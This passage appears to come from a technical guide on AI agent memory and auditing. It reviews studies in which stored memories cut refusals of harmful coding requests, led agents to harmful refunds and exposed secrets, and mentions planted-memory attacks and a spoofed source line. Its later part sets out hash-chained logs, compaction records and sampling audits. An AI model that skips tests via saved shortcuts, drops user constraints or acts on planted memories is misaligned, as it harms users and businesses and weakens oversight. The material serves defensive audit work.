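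Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, had a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B work through SWE-bench Verified for three rounds and save strategies from its attempts. They then asked it to write harmful code. Without any memory, the agent refused 99.4% of these requests. With the saved strategies in its context, it refused 54.4%, and the share of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The remaining 25% were neither refusals nor successes. The weights never changed, so the strategies must have caused the drop in refusals. But they compared this agent only with one that had no memory, so the result doesn't show whether the advice itself weakened the refusals or whether any long text about coding would have done so.

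In another experiment, a simulated customer-service agent kept a record of its actions and the ratings that followed. The researchers gave it ten test requests after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. Shortly before, the agent had received a high rating for granting an unreasonable refund, and it began to associate refunds with good ratings. Ten requests are too few to measure the change precisely, but the case shows how one rewarded mistake, once recorded in memory, can affect later behaviour.

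Shao, Ren and colleagues also tested seven models with 40 hand-written sets of experiences in sales, service, medicine and finance. With these experiences in memory, the models chose an action that harmed the user or the business in an average of 71.8% of cases, compared with none without memory. The researchers wrote the experiences to make a harmful shortcut look successful. The result shows that such memories can easily mislead a model, but the test did not measure how often ordinary work produces them.

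*Remembering More, Risking More* studies conditions closer to ordinary work. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built memories from up to about 4,000 harmless interactions in a simulated medical practice and a university office, and compared eight memory designs. They counted a violation only if the reply with memory was unsafe, the matching reply without memory was safe, and the unsafe content came from the memory. An agent with an empty memory scores zero by definition, but the violation rate usually kept rising as the memory grew. Designs that searched widely through old material reached rates of 30% to 50%, while one that kept only recent material mostly stayed at 10% to 20%. Shuffling the order of the interactions didn't remove the increase.

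Summaries sometimes created the problem. In one case, two emails stated the severance pay of two employees, £15,000 and £25,000. The agent summarised these as a range for European staff. When a third employee asked what to expect, the agent promised £20,000, which neither email supported.

The researchers then tested agents that keep their memory in plain text files. In each of 20 tests, the agent had saved a workflow that would expose a password or similar secret if followed carelessly. They varied only the amount of unrelated, harmless memory, from none to 20,000 tokens. Violations became more frequent as this memory grew in all seven combinations of model and harness, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4's violation rate reached 10% (2 of 20 tests) in one harness and 30% (6 of 20) in the other. No agent warned about the danger.

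Al-Tawaha and colleagues suggest that longer memory draws attention away from safety instructions, and that routine notes about configuration make secrets seem ordinary. Their filler text was both long and about configuration, so the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. They also chose many of the office requests because those requests had produced violations in a pilot test. The violation rates are therefore much higher than a typical user should expect, though randomly chosen requests also showed a smaller increase.

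Even an accurate memory of a preference can affect tasks where it isn't relevant. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) stored traits such as impatience or a wish to save money, then gave eight models tasks where these traits shouldn't matter. The models chose worse tool settings in 38% to 83% of cases, compared with 5% to 12% with neutral memories. The researchers had repeatedly refined the benchmark to expose this failure. Two of them also worked on Al-Tawaha's study, so the two studies aren't fully independent.

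Attackers can exploit the same persistence. *DriftGuard* (2026) describes earlier research in which planted memories affected an agent only in a later session. A test that ends with the session in which they were planted would miss their effect.

### Correcting and erasing memory

Files are much easier to correct than weights. The user of the invoice agent can open NOTES.md and delete the entry about refund tests, and the next session will load the file without it. *Your Agent May Misevolve* reports that the seven models made none of the harmful choices when they had no memory, so removing the experiences removed the problem. It also reports a separate experiment in which a smaller model became less safe after training on data it had generated itself. Further safety training raised that model's share of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below the level before the self-training.

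Telling an agent to treat its memories only as references helped less than removing them. The instruction raised the coding agent's refusals from 54.4% to 66.9% and lowered the average share of harmful choices in the hand-written cases from 71.8% to 51.4%.

According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic updates Claude’s memory to enhance customization and protect sensitive topics* (2026), users can now view everything Claude remembers, organized by topic, and edit or delete any of it. By default, Claude doesn't store information about sensitive subjects such as health or religion. The same memory now serves both the chat product and Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, so a mistake or a correction in it can affect both.

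Deleting one entry may not be enough, because the agent could have copied it or built on it. The advice to skip the refund tests might survive in a backup, in the summary of an open session, or in a script that runs every test except those. Searching for "refund" wouldn't find the script, since it lists only the tests it runs. In the severance example, deleting both emails would leave the invented range in the summary. If a provider's encrypted compaction item contains the old advice, the user can't find it by searching. If a developer has trained a model on the agent's past sessions, the advice may also have influenced the model's weights.

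Deleting the whole memory is more reliable, but it also removes useful notes. In *Experience Rot*, agents with a valid memory file completed 99% of the tasks that depended on earlier work, compared with 7% for agents without memory. Al-Tawaha and colleagues tried a more selective method, a monitor that examines the retrieved notes before the agent replies. It caught 97% to 98% of the violations, but judging by its scores, only about half of its warnings were correct in the medical practice and about 40% in the university office. A harness that discarded every flagged note would therefore lose many harmless ones.

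An agent can also recreate a note after the user deletes it. If training taught the agent to record shortcuts, that habit remains in the weights, and the agent may write the same advice after the next slow test. Instead of only deleting the entry, the user could replace it with "Always run the refund tests before finishing" and check whether the agent follows the new instruction in the next session.

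## Keeping a record that can be audited

Once the user has replaced the advice to skip the refund tests, NOTES.md contains no trace of it. If a customer reports a wrong refund a month later, someone will have to find out which sessions followed the old advice, where it came from and what information the agent had when it wrote the advice. The agent's summaries may not answer these questions, because they contain only what the agent kept.

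The operator, the person responsible for a deployed agent, therefore has to set up the record before anything goes wrong. The steps below cover what to save, how to check it, and how long to keep it.

### Step 1: Keep the original history outside the agent's control

A summary is the agent's own account of its work, so an auditor needs the original text of every instruction, response, tool call and result, including any files that the harness loaded into the context. GrepMem's harness already saves a log like this for the agent to search. If the log is used for an audit, the agent must not be able to change it. An agent with a command line can edit any file that its user account can write to, so the log should be stored under a different account or on another machine.

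*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* recommends that the harness write each record, because a model may misreport what it read or why it acted. It also links the records in a hash chain. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a text, and even a small change to the text produces a different one. Record $r_i$ gets the hash

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, r_i)$$

where $H$ is the hash function and $h_{i-1}$ is the hash of the record before it. If someone edits the fifth record, its hash and every later one stop matching. Someone who can rewrite the whole log could recompute all the hashes too, and the paper doesn't claim to protect against an operator who does this. Sending the latest hash to an outside party once a day would expose any later rewriting of older records.

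The operator also has to decide whether the agent may read the log. An agent with access can recover useful details, but it could also find another user's data. Telling the agent not to read the log may not be enough, as the forbidden file searches in Saha's long audit showed.

### Step 2: Log every compaction

The log should let a reviewer reconstruct what the model could read immediately before and after each context replacement. For the invoice agent, one entry might contain the following.

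| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Time and place in the log | 3 March, 14:32, session 14, record 212 |
| Trigger | The context reached 90,000 tokens |
| Text before | The exact request to the model, its hash and its length |
| Text after | The new context, its hash and its length, with the summary marked |
| Writer | The model's exact version, the summary prompt and the settings |
| Harness | Its version and its rule for keeping recent turns |
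| Constraints | "Ask before deleting anything": present before, missing after |
| Files | A snapshot of the shop's code and of NOTES.md |

The exact request matters because an ordinary transcript can leave out text that the harness inserted. In Saha's experiments, the agent's transcript omitted the notes that the harness added when the user sent a prompt or before the agent used a tool. Only the memory program's log showed that the agent had received them. In one run, that log listed six insertions while another counter showed five. Saha suspects the extra one came from a test before the run, but can't check because nobody kept the full log.

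Text lengths are easy to leave out of a record. *Does an Agent's History Tell You When Compaction Will Hurt?* (2026) analysed a published collection of agent runs that lacked token counts for each compaction, so it had to use the share of compaction opportunities as a substitute for the amount of text.

Text takes little space to store. At about four bytes per token, the 330,000 tokens that the invoice agent handles over three compactions take up 1.3 megabytes. In *Securing and Auditing*, a compaction record averaged 530 bytes, because it points to the stored text instead of copying it, and took a median of 82 microseconds to write. Screenshots are much larger. An agent that works through a graphical interface can fill hundreds of megabytes or more over a thousand steps, and nobody can retake a screenshot once the page has changed.

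The paper tested what such records add, using 240 artificial runs. Half were normal, and the others each contained one of six kinds of fault, such as a constraint lost in compaction or an approval used twice. The table compares the paper's records with two simpler kinds of log.

| Records kept | Faults detected, % | False alarms, % | Faults traced to the right step, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard traces of model and tool activity | 23.3 | 35.0 | 10.8 |
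| Tool calls only | 16.7 | 0 | 16.7 |
| Full records, checked by fixed rules | 91.7 | 0 | 91.7 |
| Full records, with checks by a model as well | 98.3 | 0 | 98.3 |

The fixed rules missed ten faults, and in each one a summary had dropped a constraint but no exact name or number. The model's checks found eight of the ten. When the records lacked the comparison of text before and after each rewrite, the share of runs traced correctly fell from 98.3% to 83.3%, a drop of 18 runs. Only 20 runs in the test had compaction faults, so without the comparison, investigators apparently could not trace any of them.

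These results are biased towards the paper's design, because the tests used faults that its record fields could reveal. They are good evidence that a log of tool calls contains too little information to explain a lost constraint, but they don't show how often full records would reveal the cause of a real failure.

### What earlier investigations lacked

A log of the text before and after compaction could have shown whether a summary left out Summer Yue's instruction before the agent began moving her emails to the trash.

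Researchers who study agent failures from existing logs have similar trouble. *Securing and Auditing* describes a study that replayed old runs through a program that checks rules about the order of events, such as "the user must approve before the agent deletes". The logs rarely included approvals and never included times. The program caught most attacks but also flagged 29.3% of the harmless runs, because it usually had no record of which actions a user had approved.

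Final results are also a poor substitute for intermediate ones. In another study that the paper cites, model judges tried to trace the origin of security flaws in code that had passed its tests. They agreed least when the record contained only the final file. The flaws rarely originated in the edit that added them to the code, so the judges also needed the agent's earlier work.

A hash can prove that a file changed, but other records are needed to show what changed it. Saha's harness hashed the test file that agents were forbidden to edit, and the hash check failed in all twelve graded runs. The transcripts showed that the agents were not at fault. The project's formatting program had rewrapped two lines of comments in the file every time.

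### Step 3: Version memory files and link notes to evidence

The harness should save a new version of a memory file after every write and keep the old ones. Version-control programs such as Git do this for code and can show which change introduced each line. For an agent's notes, the operator also needs a record of which session and model wrote each line, which user's task it was written for, and the source of the claim.

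Suppose the entry "Refund tests are slow, skip them unless the user asks" links to a test log from session 14 that shows the tests taking nine minutes. A reviewer can follow the link and see that the log supports "slow" but contains no reason to skip the tests. Without the link, they would have to search the whole session for a conversation about refund tests, not knowing whether there was one.

A note's source also determines how much authority it deserves. If a supplier's email claims that large refunds need no approval, the agent may save the claim without recording that it came from a supplier. *Securing and Auditing* cites an experiment in which memory systems lost the limits on a claim's authority in 48 of 49 combinations of system and model. Labelling each memory with its source's authority eliminated the resulting unauthorised actions.

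The agent shouldn't be the only source of these links. It can cite the wrong test log, and a web page can include a line that falsely attributes its text to a trusted tool. In the replay study, one planted line of this kind got past a simple source check in most of the runs that the check would otherwise have flagged. The researchers fixed this by having the program match each tool result with the call that produced it. For notes, the harness can similarly record which results were in the context when the agent wrote each line.

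*BetaMem* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) builds such links into a memory for robots. When the robot records that a key is in a drawer, the entry includes the time of the observation, the period for which the claim holds, its revision number, the identity of the source images and a status such as observed, inferred or out of date. A separate log keeps every revision, so a correction doesn't erase earlier versions. The images are stored in an archive of limited size, and a request for a deleted one returns "unavailable". This is more useful than a broken link because it tells a reviewer that the evidence once existed. *MoM* (2026) also keeps the current state of an agent's memory on top of a ledger of where each piece came from.

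Training the model that writes the memories raised the share of memory updates that met BetaMem's rules from 50.9% to 86.2% and cut the text needed per stored action by 47.3%. These results don't show what the links alone contribute. During training, a stronger model compared candidate records with the original images, and the reward penalised unsupported claims and omissions. This suggests that developers can use linked evidence for training as well as for audits.

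HELM, another system from 2026, checks the source and validity of its memories. Luo and colleagues compared it with their plain files, using the same small model and the same teacher. In its published form, which uses a second model to control the memory, HELM averaged 36.6%, compared with 64.6% for plain files and 45.3% for the untrained model. When one model both did the tasks and controlled the memory, HELM's average rose to 49.8%, and its success on coding tasks rose from zero to 29.7%. Much of the gap between HELM and plain files therefore came from dividing the work between two models. The checks may not explain the rest either, since the two systems also store and retrieve memories differently.

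*From Lossy to Verified* (2026) gives the clearest figures on token use and speed. It describes TierMem, a system that answers questions from short summaries linked to an unchangeable log and reads the log only when the summaries seem insufficient. On the LoCoMo memory test, TierMem was slightly less accurate than when it always used the log (0.851 versus 0.873), but it needed 54.1% fewer input tokens and answered 60.7% faster, according to the abstract reproduced on the website OpenTrain. The abstract doesn't compare TierMem with the same summaries without links, so it doesn't show whether the links improve the answers.

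The benefit is easier to demonstrate for investigations. When *Securing and Auditing* removed the links between pieces of text from its records, correct tracing fell from 98.3% to 48.3%. An operator can justify keeping the links for this reason even if they never help the agent finish a task.

### Step 4: Compare a random sample of summaries with their originals

Before reading the summary, the reviewer should read the original history and list the instructions still in force, the important figures and the failed attempts. Someone who starts with a fluent summary may not notice what it lacks. The comparison has to go back to the start of the session, because if an earlier summary dropped an instruction, the text just before a later compaction may lack it too.

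Suppose a proportion $p$ of summaries omits a constraint. The probability that $n$ independent checks find at least one such summary is

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

With $p = 0.02$, 60 checks give $1 - 0.98^{60} \approx 0.70$. To reach a probability of 95%, the reviewer needs

$$n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.98} \approx 148.3$$

which means 149 checks.

| Summaries that omit a constraint | Chance of finding one in 60 checks | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
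|---|---|---|
| 1% | 45% | 299 |
| 2% | 70% | 149 |
| 5% | 95% | 59 |
| 10% | More than 99% | 29 |

If 60 checks find no omissions, the operator can rule out, with 95% confidence, only omission rates above about 5%. The true rate could easily be 2%, and at that rate an agent that compacts its context a thousand times a month would lose a constraint about 20 times.

The calculation assumes that the reviewer notices every omission. If they notice only 80%, the detectable rate is 1.6% instead of 2%, and they need 186 checks. The operator can measure the share they notice by removing constraints from some summaries and mixing these into the sample without telling the reviewer.

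The checks must also be independent. A run that loses a constraint at its first compaction may omit it from fifty summaries in a row, so the reviewer should take one summary from each run, and only from runs in which someone stated a constraint. If a quarter of all runs contain one, a sample drawn from all runs would need about 596 summaries to include 149 useful ones. Saha cites a heavy user of a coding agent who counted 59 compactions in 26 days. At that rate, collecting 149 summaries would take that person more than two months, even if every compaction came from a separate run.

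An operator may want to check risky runs more often, such as those in which the agent can delete files or has just received a new summary prompt. These checks should supplement the random sample. *Does an Agent's History Tell You When Compaction Will Hurt?* reports only a "modest, bounded effect" when it uses an agent's history to predict harm, so a reviewer who relies on warning signs will probably miss some failures.

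Language models can help with the reading, but the record should show who did it. In that same study, two language models from different families did the audit that the plan had assigned to people. The study had fixed the new procedure before the models began, and it disclosed the change, so readers can judge how far to trust the result. An operator's audit log should disclose such changes too.

### Step 5: Resume some runs from both versions

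A reviewer can find what a summary left out by comparing it with the text it replaced. To learn whether the omission matters, the reviewer can restore the files as they were at the compaction and let the agent continue in two isolated copies, one with the context from before the compaction and one with the context from after it. Neither copy should be able to send real emails or change live data.

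One pair of continuations isn't enough, because a model can act differently even when it starts twice from the same text. Suppose the invoice agent runs the refund tests in 90% of continuations from its full history and 30% of those from its summary. A pair with one of each disagrees with a probability of

$$0.9 \times 0.7 + 0.1 \times 0.3 = 0.66$$

But two continuations from the full history also disagree 18% of the time. The reviewer therefore needs several continuations from each version to compare the difference between the versions with the variation within each.

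*RECAP* makes a similar comparison during training, but it measures token probabilities, which many providers don't reveal. A reviewer can instead compare actions, such as which files the agent opens, which tests it runs and whether it asks before deleting anything. An ordinary continuation may never involve deletion, so the reviewer can give both copies a request that makes it tempting, such as freeing disk space.

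The same method works for notes. When Luo and colleagues repeated their test of swapped and emptied notes on the agent that learned from a teacher, emptied notes did the most harm. An operator could resume a real session with and without a suspicious entry, such as the advice to skip the refund tests, to see whether it still has any effect.

Continuations need the same model and harness as the original run, so the reviewer should run them before the provider retires the model. Later compactions are harder to test because the full history may no longer fit in the model's context window. In that case, the reviewer can restore only the missing constraint or fact to the summary and check whether the agent's behaviour changes.

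### When the compacted state is encrypted

If the provider returns an encrypted item, a reviewer can still audit much of the record. Before compaction, the operator's program can save every instruction, visible response and tool result. It can also save the encrypted item with its hash, the time and the model, so that the reviewer can later prove which item the agent resumed from. The reviewer can also resume the agent from that item in an isolated copy and compare its actions with those it takes when given the full visible history.

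Reviewers can test what an encrypted compaction item preserves by asking the agent questions. In *Context Compaction Theory*, Tirmazi and Bishop (2026) evaluated Anthropic's compaction service by asking whether particular elements had belonged to an earlier set. They compare such a service with a Bloom filter, a compact data structure that never rejects a member of a set but sometimes accepts a non-member. The comparison gives a standard for how well a state of a given size could perform. Reviewers can run the test without access to the state. For the invoice agent, a reviewer could place a list of order numbers in a tool result, force a compaction and then ask about numbers on and off the list. The list shouldn't be in a user message, because the provider may keep user messages word for word outside the encrypted item.

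A reviewer can't compare the encrypted item with the original line by line. If the agent gives a wrong answer, the reviewer can't tell whether compaction lost the fact or the agent failed to use it. A correct answer doesn't show what else the item contains. The reviewer also can't prove that a password is absent, remove one bad instruction, or find reasoning that the provider never displayed. If any of this is essential, the operator needs a plain-text summary or an agreement that the provider will supply a readable copy after an incident.

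A readable request may not include everything that affected the model, because providers and operators often reuse stored computation from earlier text. *Securing and Auditing* cites a test in which a harness cancelled part of a run but the server kept the stored computation. In 25 of 63 cases, the cancelled text changed a later decision even though the new request didn't contain it. Rebuilding the stored computation fixed every case. Operators who run their own servers should therefore log which stored computation each request used. When a provider hides this, they should record it as unknown.

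### Step 6: Set rules for access, retention and deletion

A complete history can contain customers' addresses, employees' messages and passwords. The operator should decide who may read it, require a reason for each access, and log the access. Most reviewers can start with times, lengths, hashes and the results of checks, and request the original text only for the cases they investigate.

Hashes alone don't protect short pieces of data. If a record contains the hash of a six-digit customer number, anyone can hash all million possibilities and find the match. *Securing and Auditing* therefore suggests keyed hashes, which require a secret key to compute, and an encrypted or restricted store for the full text. Because the chain contains only the hashes, the operator can delete the text and still verify the rest of the log.

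How long to keep the text depends on how long problems take to discover. Suppose the shop discovers half of its wrong refunds within 30 days and 95% within 120 days. If it deletes the text after 30 days, investigators will lack the original history in half of the cases. Keeping the text for 120 days would cover nearly all of them but expose four times as much customer data to a leak. A reasonable compromise is to keep the full text for 30 days in low-risk sessions and 120 days in sessions where the agent could change payments or delete data. The operator should suspend deletion for any session under investigation.

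Memory files complicate record-keeping because a note may last for years. *Securing and Auditing* recommends keeping the passages behind a note for as long as the note exists, so that its source link still works. If a customer has those passages deleted, the operator should also review the notes that depend on them. BetaMem's deletion command reports both the deletion and what happened to the dependent records.

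It helps to keep unnecessary personal data out of lasting memory. *Memorizing Who, Knowing How* (2026) has a written rule for this. Its assistant may save lasting facts about the current user, reusable procedures and the results of the user's tasks, but not "quoted or forwarded third-party conversations" or stories about other people. If a conversation contains nothing worth saving, the assistant makes a single call to save_raw and leaves its organised memory unchanged. Its name suggests that this call stores the conversation in its original form. If so, other people's details would still be on disk, and the deletion rule would have to cover the raw copy too.
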